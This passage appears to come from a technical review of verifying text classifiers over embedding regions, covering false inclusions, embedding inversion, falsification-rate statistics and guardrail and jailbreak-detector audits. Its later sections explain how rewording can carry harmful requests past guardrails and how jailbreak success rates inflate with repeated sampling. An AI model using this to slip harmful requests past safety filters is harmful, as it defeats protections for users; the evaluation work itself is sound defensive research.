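For 64 paragraphs with a median length of about 110 tokens, the gap was positive in every case with text-embedding-3-large and in 63 cases with the open encoder. This looks encouraging for longer text, but GPT-5 may have altered more of the paragraphs than intended. The embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2cos, where cos is their cosine similarity. Koomullil reports a median gap of 0.465 between full paraphrases and changed attributes. In half of the paragraphs, even the nearest changed attribute must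 therefore have had a cosine similarity of at most 0.77 with the original, which is surprisingly low for a change to one detail in 110 tokens.

The preprint is also about document retrieval, where changing a name or date usually changes which document is needed. In a classifier, many of these edits would not change the class. A medical filter should accept the same question about ibuprofen or paracetamol, so a small distance between the two versions does no harm. To use the gap for a classifier, a researcher should include only class-changing edits in the second list. This can raise R_sig, so classification may be easier than these figures suggest.

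### Too sensitive or too invariant

When the gap is negative, the nearest sentence with a different meaning lies inside the ball of radius R_inv, so a classifier that gives one class throughout the ball must give that sentence the same class as the original. If the change in meaning also changes the correct class, a successful robustness proof guarantees that the classifier gets at least one of the two sentences wrong.

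The same conflict exists for images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish sensitivity-based adversarial examples, which change the model's answer but not the correct one, from invariance-based examples, which change the correct answer but not the model's. They made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign a different class, but that stayed within the distance for which a certified model provably kept its answer. They also found that defences against sensitivity-based examples can make models more vulnerable to invariance-based ones.

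A false inclusion is the textual equivalent of an invariance-based example. Standard attacks can't find one because they search for inputs that change the classifier's answer. Adversarial training inside boxes can't detect one either, since it penalises every change of answer within a box, including correct ones.

The extreme case is the adversarially trained robot-identity head with the largest encoder, which had moved far toward labelling everything positive. It missed only 1% of altered positive sentences, so a test using only meaning-preserving paraphrases would make it look excellent.

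Deleting words is a systematic way to test whether a model is too invariant. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020) study models that keep their answer after losing much of the text, a fault they call under-sensitivity. They use interval bounds to prove that a model doesn't become more confident, whichever words are deleted. The answer may stay the same, since a deletion may be harmless, but the model shouldn't become more certain with less evidence. This condition can be checked without judging every shortened text.

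Deletions are also convenient to search. "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" has nine words, so there are 510 ways to delete some but not all of them. A computer can embed every shortened version and list those that fall inside the box, which would make the search exhaustive for this type of edit. "Tell me if you are a chatbot" belongs in the box, and "Can u tell me if you are a" probably doesn't.

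### Working back from a vector to a sentence

The searches so far all start with text. A search could instead start with a point in the region and look for a sentence there, which might find wordings that no generator would have produced.

Casadio and colleagues regard it as impossible to go from a region back to sentences. They write that the encoder is "not invertible", which makes it difficult for people to understand which sentences a region contains. Most vectors can't be turned back into sentences, but it may still be possible to recover a sentence from a vector that is its embedding.

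Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed texts from their embeddings in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They trained a model to guess the text, embed its guess, and correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the target, repeating this several times. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and most questions to a chatbot are shorter than that. It needs a separately trained model for each encoder, a requirement that *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, removes.

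Those results are for vectors that came from real texts, and a random point in a box is harder to invert. In a 30-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1, the centre is only 0.05 from each wall, but a random point is typically about 0.16 from the centre. There may be no sentence whose vector is near such a point, and the closest text an inverter can find may lie outside the box.

PCA complicates the problem further. An inverter for the smallest encoder needs all 384 numbers of an embedding, but the box limits only 30 directions, so the search has to choose values for the other 354.

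One practical way to do this would start from a known negative sentence outside the box:

1. Move each of its 30 coordinates to the nearest value within the box's limits. If the limits are 0.09 and 0.15 and the coordinate is 0.20, it becomes 0.15.
2. Keep the sentence's own values in the other 354 directions, and convert the result back to a 384-number vector.
3. Use the inverter to find texts whose embeddings are close to that vector.
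4. Embed those texts again, keep any that fall inside the box, and have a person judge their class.

The search starts in the part of the box closest to the negative sentence, where a false inclusion seems most likely. The inverter doesn't have to be accurate, because step 4 tests the actual text. A bad guess wastes time but can't produce a spurious false inclusion. If the search finds nothing, the box may contain no such sentence, or the inverter may be biased toward fluent text and miss the strange wordings people type.

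Inversion could also help with boxes that fail verification. Even if no sentence has exactly the embedding that the verifier returns as a counterexample, an inverter could search for texts with nearby embeddings. If one of them falls inside the box, belongs to the right class and is misclassified by N, it is a real error. If repeated attempts find none, the counterexample may lie in a part of the box where no sentence embeds.

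## Falsification rates as a measure of how far a proof generalises

A falsification rate measures how often a search finds false inclusions. It depends on the verified regions, but also on what the researcher counts, how many sentences the search tries and who judges them, so it is hard to interpret without these details.

### Two rates with different denominators

A search produces two rates:

*region rate = (verified regions with at least one false inclusion) / (verified regions searched)*

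*sentence rate = (false inclusions found) / (sentences tried).*

The region rate estimates the share of verified regions that contain at least one sentence that doesn't belong there, while the sentence rate estimates how often a sentence from a particular source falls in a region where it doesn't belong. When Casadio and colleagues searched the filtered robot-identity boxes, the region rate was about 0.4% of verified boxes, and the sentence rate was 0.25% of 40,270 candidates.

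The chance that a message inside a verified box has the wrong class depends partly on how common each class is, so neither rate gives it alone. The boxes contained 21.65% of the positive rewordings and 0.25% of the negative ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 messages to a chatbot ask whether it is human, and the same percentages apply. The boxes would then contain about 22 identity questions and 25 other messages, so more than half of the messages inside them would be misclassified. The real share should be lower, because many negative sentences in the dataset resemble identity questions and most ordinary messages don't.

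### More tries falsify more regions

Suppose each try has an independent probability p of finding a false inclusion in a region. The probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

If each try has a probability p = 2% of falsifying the region, a search falsifies it with probability 9.6% after 5 tries and 63.6% after 50. More tries can therefore raise the region rate more than sixfold without any change in the regions, while the sentence rate stays near 2%.

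How fast the region rate rises depends on how the false inclusions are spread. The table compares two sets of 100 regions, each with an average sentence rate of 2%.

| Spread of false inclusions | Regions falsified after 5 tries each | After 50 tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Every region has a rate of 2% | 9.6% | 63.6% |
| Four regions have a rate of 50%, the rest 0% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

A researcher could fix the second set by removing four boxes, but would need to redraw every box in the first. The researcher can't tell these cases apart from the sentence rate, and barely can from the region rate after five tries, so it helps to report the region rate at several numbers of tries.

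Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a language model's safety training, has the same difficulty. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. For the 89% figure, a request counted as a success if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% figure was based on one response per request. Even with a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 responses would succeed about 98% of the time.

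They also ran their own test, with 49 responses to each of 100 requests. Making the model's output more random left the average success rate per response near 20%, except at the most random settings, but raised the share of requests with at least one success. The extra randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that previously had almost none, which is enough over 49 tries.

The number of tries is also an incomplete measure of search effort. Casadio and colleagues checked every candidate against every box, so each box had 40,270 tries, but most candidates had no realistic chance of entering most boxes. A guided search with 500 tries aimed at one box could test that box much more strongly.

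### What a clean search establishes

A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the sentence rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false inclusions in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates that would make a clean result less likely than 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

*p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).*

| Clean draws | Upper bound on the sentence rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
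| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is roughly 3/n, so each tenfold reduction requires ten times as many draws.

The bound applies only to the source from which the sentences were sampled. If Vicuna wrote all 300 sentences, the bound covers sentences that Vicuna would write under the same prompt and settings. It provides no evidence about the blunt or ungrammatical wordings that Vicuna rarely produces.

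Three hundred draws spread over 100 regions bound the average rate across those regions, but the three draws in each region only put that region's rate below 63%. If a researcher computes a separate 95% bound for each region, up to five of the 100 bounds could be wrong on average.

A researcher might also remove the bad boxes and report that the rest contain no false inclusions. That result follows automatically if the researcher tests the remaining boxes on the same sentences used to decide which ones to keep, so a new bound requires new sentences.

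### Rewordings of one question are not independent evidence

Suppose the 300 sentences are 15 rewordings of each of 20 questions. If the encoder places one rewording of "Are you a liar?" inside a verified region, it will probably place others there too. In the extreme case, all 15 rewordings of a question would give the same result, and the search would have only 20 independent results. The upper bound would then be 13.9% instead of 1.0%.

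The usual approximation for partly related results divides the sample size by

*1 + (m − 1)ρ,*

where m is the number of rewordings per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 15 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 sentences are worth about 37 independent ones, and the bound is about 7.7%.

Draws for a single fixed question can still be independent if the generator writes each rewording in a separate call with the same prompt and settings. The bound then applies to that generator's rewordings of that question. Draws aren't independent if one prompt asks for 100 different rewordings, because the model avoids repeating earlier ones.

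Removing duplicates also changes the bound. If a generator produces "Are you a chump?" in 40 of 100 calls, that sentence should count 40 times. Deleting the copies leaves a more varied sample, which is useful for finding failures but no longer represents the generator's output.

### Errors by the judge

A false inclusion counts only if someone decides that the sentence belongs to another class. Let α be the true share of judged sentences that are false inclusions. If the judge correctly flags a share TPR of these and wrongly flags a share FPR of the rest, the expected observed rate, in the form that Chouldechova and colleagues give, is

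*observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).*

Suppose 1% of the sentences inside the verified regions are false inclusions, and a language model used as a judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the valid sentences. The observed rate of false inclusions would be 5.85%, and about 85% of the flagged sentences would actually be valid.

The region rate is even more sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because one is enough to falsify a region. If a clean region contains 50 valid sentences and the judge wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 1%, the region has a 39.5% chance of appearing falsified.

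 *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses this kind of bias by building on the Rogan–Gladen estimator from medical screening, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes as

*corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).*

Sensitivity is the TPR, and specificity is 1 − FPR. With the figures above, the corrected rate is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 1%, as it should be.

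The correction works poorly when false inclusions are rare. Suppose the 95% specificity came from 60 valid sentences, three of which the judge wrongly flagged. If it had flagged one more, the estimated specificity would be 93.3% and the corrected rate would be about −1%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case in which the specificity for one dataset depended on three labels and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

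*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate scales as 1/J², where J is the denominator in the formula. A judge with J = 0.2 therefore produces 25 times the variance of a perfect judge. Reusing error rates from one setting in another can also make the bias worse when J is small. A judge tested only on typing errors may make different mistakes on full rewordings, in which case the correction would use the wrong error rates.

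A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still give them different rates when their true rates are the same. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on the outputs of two systems, and both have a true rate of 50%. The judge's expected rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other, because its mix of false alarms and misses differs between them. A comparison of two encoders' falsification rates could be wrong for the same reason.

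When false inclusions are rare, people can read every sentence the model flags. This removes most false alarms but doesn't find the false inclusions the model missed. To estimate how many it missed, people also need to label a random sample of the sentences it accepted, without seeing its classifications. Where annotators disagree, as they did about the robot-identity labels, a researcher can report the rate under each annotator's labels.

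### Why an average does not bound an attacker

A sentence rate is an average, so it doesn't rule out failures that an attacker could search for. If 1% of a generator's sentences are false inclusions, an attacker who samples 500 sentences independently has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. An attacker can also use wordings that the generator never produces, and the bound doesn't apply to those.

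Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that adaptive sampling concentrates on difficult cases, so its failure rate doesn't represent typical performance. Searching as an attacker would can prove that a region contains a false inclusion, but estimating the sentence rate requires separate random draws.

### A bound that allows early stopping

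Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the results look convincing, which can invalidate ordinary confidence intervals. In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that stays valid even when researchers stop early in this way. They test whether a language model that other researchers might train on debates between stronger models has become worse at related questions because of that training.

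For one question, they draw paraphrases from a fixed generator. D is 1 if the model's probability of the correct answer has not fallen by more than a set threshold, scaled by its improvement on the question used in training, and 0 if it has. The unknown quantity π is the probability that a random paraphrase has D = 1. To test whether π is at most some value τ, they multiply the results:

*E(t) = (D₁/τ) × (D₂/τ) × … × (D_t/τ).*

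This is like starting with one unit and betting everything on each paraphrase being clean. Each clean result multiplies the stake by 1/τ, and one failure reduces it to zero. If π is no higher than τ, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/η is at most η. With τ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, the stake has to reach 20, which takes 299 clean draws.

Applying the test to every τ gives a lower bound on π:

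*L(t) = η^(1/t) while every draw is clean, and L(t) = 0 after a failure.*

This bound holds after every draw simultaneously with probability at least 1 − η. After 300 draws without a failure, L is 0.990 at 95% confidence, the same as in the ordinary calculation. Allowing early stopping does not weaken the bound here, because a single failure removes it entirely. However, a researcher who discards a failed run and starts again loses the guarantee.

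Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for several generators. They compute L for each one and take the lowest. The lowest value holds for all the generators at the original confidence level, because it can be too high only if the bound for the worst generator is too high.

In the experiments, a search first tries 100 paraphrases of each question. If it finds no failure, the test draws up to 100 new paraphrases from each of two generators, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8. At 95% confidence, 100 draws without a failure can show only that π, the probability that a drawn paraphrase causes no failure, is at least 97.0%.

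The initial search found a failure for 90 of 222 questions with a model trained on honest debates, and for 103 with one trained on debates that included a manipulative participant. Yet the second model had higher average accuracy on these questions. The counts depend on search effort, as a region rate does. If the tries were independent, the count of 90 could mean that every question fails on about 0.5% of its paraphrases, or that 41% of questions fail on all of their paraphrases.

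### From a generator to real users

A bound for generated sentences is more useful if it transfers to sentences that people write. Wang and colleagues' transfer theorem uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of sentences. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no sentences in common. If users' wordings are within distance r of the tested generators, or of any mixture of them, then

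*π for users ≥ L − r,*

or zero if L − r is negative.

For example, suppose a generator writes wordings A and B half the time each, while users choose A 40% of the time, B 30% and a third wording, C, 30%. The distance between the two distributions is 0.3. If 300 draws without a failure put the generator's failure rate below 1%, then by the theorem the users' rate is below 31%. The extra 30 percentage points are needed because the generator never wrote C, which could fail every time.

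The audit does not estimate r, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bounding it can be difficult. It is easier to show that r is large. If 40% of users' questions spell "you" as "u" and only 1% of the generator's do, r is at least 0.39, and the theorem can't guarantee users a failure rate below 39%, however many clean sentences the generator produces.

A researcher applying these results to verified regions would first have to fix the encoder, the head, the regions and the rule for judging sentences. D would be 0 for a false inclusion and 1 for any other sentence. The theorems don't require the sentences to be paraphrases, so the generator could instead write edits that change the class, which are more likely to be false inclusions. But any errors by the judge would carry over into the bound, whereas Wang and colleagues calculate D directly from model probabilities.

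The regions would also have to be nearly free of false inclusions. At a sentence rate of 0.25%, the chance of 300 clean draws is about 47%, so more than half of audits would end with a bound of zero. An ordinary interval with a sample size chosen in advance would be more informative because it allows for a few failures. The same applies to coverage, since the first missed paraphrase would reduce the bound to zero.

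Finally, the researcher would need evidence about r, which probably means a sample of real messages. If that sample were large and random, it would be simpler to test the classifier on it directly. The theorem would then mainly help with later changes in how people write, if someone could justify a limit on those changes.

### A sound region or a weak search

A low falsification rate is some evidence that a region corresponds to meaning. If the encoder mixed up identity questions and insults throughout the space, even an unguided search through thousands of negative sentences should find many false inclusions. The evidence is stronger if different generators and a guided search also fail to find them.

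A weak search would also produce a low falsification rate. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated systems that were worse at answering chemistry questions. Audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed the weakness, but an auditor who knew where to look needed only about 15 to 25 answers to prove it was there.

The method separates the claim that no sizeable group of inputs has a success rate below a chosen threshold from the claim that a particular auditor will eventually find such a group. Rejecting the second claim means only that the system passed that audit. It becomes evidence that no such group exists if the auditor's strategy is guaranteed to find one whenever it exists, given enough tries. In the experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of inputs, so even a perfect auditor could miss false inclusions as rare as those in the robot-identity data.

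A clean result is stronger evidence that a region is sound when the search is better at exposing flaws. Suppose half the regions are flawed. If the search exposes 90% of the flawed ones, a region with a clean result has a 91% chance of being sound. If it exposes only 5%, the chance is 51%, barely higher than the 50% before the search.

Researchers can estimate how often the search finds a flaw by planting some. They can draw extra boxes that deliberately include a sentence of the wrong class, keep those that pass verification, and count how many the search exposes without access to the planted sentence. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the estimate is likely to be too high.

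A region can also have a low falsification rate because it contains hardly any sentences, as with the smallest medical cubes. It is therefore useful to compare the semantic boxes with plain cubes of the same volume around the same questions. If the cubes have equally few false inclusions but lower coverage, the semantic boxes are better. If both figures are similar for the boxes and cubes, the rewordings have contributed little.

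### Figures to report together

Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting the type of region, the rewordings used to draw it, and its volume, verifiability, coverage and embedding error. Anyone reporting a falsification rate also needs to name the generator, the judge and the number of tries. All the figures in this table are invented.

| What to report | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Verifiability | 400 of 1,000 boxes (40%) |
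| Coverage by verified boxes | 600 of 2,000 paraphrases written by people (30%) |
| Paraphrases outside verified boxes that the head misclassifies | 84 of 2,000 (4.2%) |
| Random search | 50 class-changing edits per verified box, written by a language model in separate calls |
| Sentence rate, random search | 40 of 20,000 (0.2%) |
| Region rate, random search | 12 of 400 (3%) |
| Guided search | 500 word swaps per verified box, chosen to move towards it |
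| Region rate, guided search | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Planted flaws exposed | Random search 5 of 50, guided search 45 of 50 |
| Judge | Two people who could not see the search results: 31 false inclusions in the random search by one person's labels, 52 by the other's, 40 after discussion |

Of the paraphrases, 70% fall outside the verified boxes, and the head misclassifies 6% of those. The sentence-level falsification rate is between 0.16% and 0.26%, depending on whose labels are used, before allowing for chance. The guided search has no sentence-level rate because its candidates were selected using earlier results.

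If the false inclusions were spread evenly across the boxes, the random search should have falsified about 38. It falsified 12, so the false inclusions are concentrated in fewer boxes. The other 388 boxes may still contain some, because 50 draws without a false inclusion only show, at 95% confidence, that they make up less than 5.8% of a box's sentences.

The planted flaws help reconcile the two region rates. The random search found 10% of them, so its 12 falsified boxes give an estimate of about 120 flawed boxes in total. The guided search found 90%, so its 120 falsified boxes give an estimate of about 133. Both estimates assume that natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. They put the share of verified boxes that contain a false inclusion at roughly a third, compared with the 3% that would have been reported from the random search alone.

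## Applying region verification to guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a filter that scores a user's prompt to a language model, the model's response, or both, and blocks or flags the text if the score crosses a threshold. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, note that many guardrails receive both texts but are instructed to evaluate only the response.

Both kinds of mismatch between region and meaning matter more for a guardrail classifier than for a chatbot's disclosure filter. If the region misses a paraphrase, a harmful request may get through because someone worded it differently. If the region wrongly includes a harmless text, the filter provably blocks it.

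In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues apply region verification to three guardrails that they trained themselves. Developers usually evaluate guardrails by red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its failures. Kezins and colleagues object that red-teaming can rule out only the attacks someone tried.

### Three classifiers and a region of harm

The classifiers are built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and are trained to recognise harmful text using AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset. The regions come from 10,000 harmful records in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of toxic text about social groups. Another 100 benign records serve as a test.

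Kezins and colleagues draw their boxes in the last hidden state, the vector that summarises the whole text just before the final layer. Like ANTONIO, they rotate the boxes to fit the data, but they keep all of the hidden state's dimensions (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), whereas ANTONIO reduces them to 30.

A single box encloses all 10,000 records, whatever group or subject they concern. The box is meant to represent harm in general, or at least toxicity, so verifying it doesn't test whether the classifier treats two wordings of the same sentence alike. A certificate for the box also doesn't cover types of harm missing from the records, such as help with weapons or self-harm.

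### The lowest score in a box

The final layer multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the sigmoid function σ to turn this raw score z into a number between 0 and 1:

*z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).*

The classifier flags the text if σ(z) exceeds the threshold τ. Because σ(z) increases with z, the vector with the lowest raw score z in a box also has the lowest final score σ(z).

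As in interval bound propagation, each coordinate takes its lower limit lᵢ if its weight is positive and its upper limit uᵢ if its weight is negative:

*lowest z = (the sum of wᵢlᵢ over positive weights) + (the sum of wᵢuᵢ over negative weights) + b.*

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, and the coordinates lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1.5]. The lowest raw score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. The box passes at a threshold of 0.48 but fails at 0.80, where the vector (1, 1.5) is a counterexample.

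The result is exact here because there is only one layer and each coordinate appears in it once. The calculation needs one multiplication per dimension, so even the Llama classifier takes almost no time to check.

The simplicity of the final layer also limits what a proof can add, because the vectors that the classifier flags all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If every record in a group scores above the threshold, so does every vector in their convex hull, and no verifier is needed. Verifying a box around the group adds only the space between the hull and the box's walls, which may contain no text. The safeNLP heads have a hidden layer, so their boundaries can bend, and the records' scores don't guarantee that the rest of the hull is above the threshold.

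The proof covers only the final layer, so it does not show that the hidden state represents harm. *False Sense of Security* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It finds that probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, learn trigger words and instruction patterns instead of harmfulness. Kezins and colleagues also trained the earlier layers, so this finding may not fully apply to their classifiers.

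### Why the single boxes had to fail

Every box configuration returned SAT with all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues conclude that each classifier has "safety holes", meaning vectors inside the harmful region that it fails to flag.

The table compares two thresholds with the lowest score among the 10,000 records used to draw the boxes. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between flagging harmful records and passing benign ones. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score among 100 harmful evaluation records, so the classifier flags all 100.

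| Classifier | Optimal threshold | Pessimistic threshold | Lowest score among the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The single box is built to contain every record, so the lowest-scoring record is already a counterexample. Running each classifier on its 10,000 records was therefore enough to establish the SAT results for single boxes, without any verification.

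Kezins and colleagues report that the low scores confirm the SAT results aren't artefacts of loose boxes. This is correct for the single boxes, but the same scores weaken the larger claim that verification exposed failures an ordinary test would miss.

At the pessimistic threshold, a SAT result was almost certain. If the 100 evaluation records are a random sample of the 10,000, there is a 99% chance that one of the other 9,900 has the lowest score.

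Some of the low scores may be right. In one of the low-scoring exchanges that Kezins and colleagues print, the response is harmless on its own, so the correct label depends on whether the guardrail should judge the prompt or the response.

Removing the misclassified records probably wouldn't make the boxes pass, because a box in thousands of dimensions has extreme corners. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates contributes to the raw score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The raw scores of actual texts then have a standard deviation of 0.01 × √4096 = 0.64. If the box extends four standard deviations either way in every dimension, the corner with the worst value in every coordinate has a raw score 0.04 × 4,096 ≈ 164 below average. The verifier could therefore still return SAT for a classifier that gets every record right by a wide margin.

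For GPT-2, an UNSAT answer would have been worse, because it would have proved that the classifier flags everything in its box, including roughly half of the benign test records. Kezins and colleagues drew this box around 9,900 of the harmful records and tested it on 100 held-out harmful records and the 100 benign ones. It contained 83% of the held-out harmful records, with a precision of 56%. Under the usual definition of precision, about 65 of the benign records would also be inside, but they define it as the share of benign records correctly left out, which would put 44 inside. BERT's box had a precision near 100%, so this problem barely affects it.

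### Why the Llama box misses most new records

Llama's single box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful records. Kezins and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a vast area that a box can't capture. The number of dimensions alone may explain the low percentage.

The earlier formula for boxes around rewordings gives a new record a ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ chance of falling inside the box, where n is the number of records and d is the number of independent dimensions. With 9,900 records, the chance is 86% for 768 dimensions, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and 44% for Llama's 4,096. The spread of the records doesn't affect the result, because stretching them also stretches the box.

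GPT-2's measured figure, 83%, is close to this prediction. Llama's 23% is well below it, but the rotation may explain part of the gap. The method picks axes to fit the construction records, so new records vary more than the construction records along some of those axes.

If Llama's box had passed verification, its guarantee would have covered about a quarter of new harmful records. In the ordinary test, the classifier flagged all 100 held-out harmful records and wrongly flagged three of the 100 benign ones.

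### Boxes around clusters

Kezins and colleagues also divide the records into clusters and draw a box around each one. They use HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and needs only a minimum cluster size, not the number of clusters. For the final verification, they set this minimum to 500 for BERT, 350 for GPT-2 and 25 for Llama.

These boxes also returned SAT, but the explanation for the single boxes may not apply, because HDBSCAN can treat isolated points as noise and leave them out of every cluster. A harmful record with a score of 0.003 has a raw score of about −5.8, while Llama's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a raw score of about 1.4. A record that far below the threshold may well be isolated. It could then lie outside every box, and something else would have to explain the SAT result.

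Conversely, 25 or more misclassified records that resemble one another could form their own cluster, which would be a useful discovery about the classifier. Kezins and colleagues report the lowest scores over all the records, so their figures don't distinguish the two cases.

Comparing the lowest score among each cluster's members with the lowest score in its box would show whether any member fails or only the box does. If a member scores below the threshold, the classifier has a real error there. If every member passes and only the box fails, the counterexample may be a corner of the box that no text maps to. Kezins and colleagues say that nobody can turn such a vector back into text, although the inversion methods described earlier might find a text near it.

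The published results give one result per classifier, which is SAT if even one box fails. A classifier that fails on one box out of twenty therefore gets the same result as one that fails on all twenty. Reporting the share of boxes that passed would be more informative.

Clustering didn't solve the coverage problem either. The share of held-out harmful records inside Llama's boxes rose to 28% at best, while precision fell from 89% to about 64%. For GPT-2, precision rose to about 65%, but the share of harmful records inside the boxes dropped from 83% to about 61%. Boxes around very small clusters are especially unlikely to contain new records, because 25 records can vary in at most 25 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and a box aligned exactly with them has no width in the rest.

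### Certificates from a Gaussian mixture

The third type of region has soft edges. Kezins and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to the harmful records, which models them as coming from one or more bell-shaped clouds. They then calculate the share of this distribution that the classifier would flag.

The calculation is short because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian coordinates is also Gaussian. If a cloud has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together, its raw scores have mean m = wᵀμ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw. The share above the threshold is

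*1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m)/s),*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ln(τ/(1 − τ)) converts the threshold into a raw score. For several clouds, the result is an average of these shares, weighted by the size of each cloud.

Suppose the weights are again 2 and −1, and the two coordinates are independent Gaussians with means of 1.5 and 0.75 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The raw scores then have a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 0.72. At a threshold of 0.80, which is a raw score of 1.39, the classifier flags 88% of the distribution. Without the Gaussian assumption, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that it flags at least 59%.

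| Classifier | Clouds | Mixture coverage, optimal threshold | Held-out harmful records flagged | Mixture coverage, pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| BERT | 1 | 55% | 86% | 100% |

The third and fourth columns both estimate the share of harmful text that the classifier flags at its optimal threshold. They agree fairly well for GPT-2, but the differences for BERT and Llama are too large to be explained by the small test size of 100 records, unless those records are unusually easy.

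Kezins and colleagues describe BERT's drop to 55% as a "coverage collapse" that reveals a thinly populated safety margin. A poor fit to the scores could produce the same drop. Suppose 86% of harmful records have a raw score of 0.25, slightly above BERT's threshold of −0.08, and the other 14% have a raw score of −1.45. The classifier flags 86% of the records, but a single Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts only 56% above the optimal threshold and nearly 100% above the pessimistic one. These invented scores reproduce the measured rate and, within a percentage point, the mixture figures.

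Llama's estimated coverage may be too low because Kezins and colleagues treat the 4,096 dimensions within each cloud as uncorrelated. They had too few records to estimate how all the dimensions vary together. If high values in some dimensions tend to offset low values in others, this assumption makes the raw scores look more variable than they are, which can lower the estimate. They also describe Llama's coverage as stable across thresholds, but its two thresholds are the same number.

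The mixture figures are therefore exact for the fitted distribution but only estimates of how the classifier handles harmful text. A simpler estimate is the percentage of the 10,000 records that score above the threshold. It requires no Gaussian assumption and has a sampling error of at most about one percentage point, but it also applies only to text like ToxiGen's.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

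Unlike verification over these regions, Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* tests rewording directly. It measures how often each of five production classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) rejects paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from the XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard collections.

At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. These rates probably overstate how often the classifiers block ordinary messages, because the prompts are unusually difficult. *TERM* (2026) describes XSTest as 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones through sensitive words or ambiguous phrasing. A high rejection rate also isn't evidence that a classifier is inconsistent, since one that rejects 92% of the paraphrases may reject most of the originals too.

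To measure the effect of wording, Punjabi treats detection as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the prompt is harmless, so a Type I error is blocking a harmless prompt. Suppose a prompt has nine paraphrases and the ten texts are exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes the original from the rest. The original's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. With any classifier, a rule that blocks the prompt only when it outscores all nine paraphrases would block a harmless prompt at most 10% of the time.

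Punjabi uses this idea to set a separate threshold for each prompt. The classifiers then blocked fewer harmless prompts, between 11% and 23%, but they also detected fewer harmful ones. Their detection rate on JailbreakBench fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes JailbreakBench as a set of 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories.

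Much of that loss may be built into the method. If the threshold for a harmful prompt comes from its own paraphrases, and they are equally harmful, the original should not tend to outscore them. Even a classifier that recognised harm perfectly would flag the original about as often as a harmless prompt. Four of the five classifiers ended up at 10% to 14%, which Punjabi calls close to the structural floor, and Llama Guard 4 kept 42%. Punjabi proposes using this difference to identify classifiers that have learned to ignore wording. By the reasoning above, the higher figure would suggest that a classifier is sensitive to wording, because the original often outscores texts with the same meaning.

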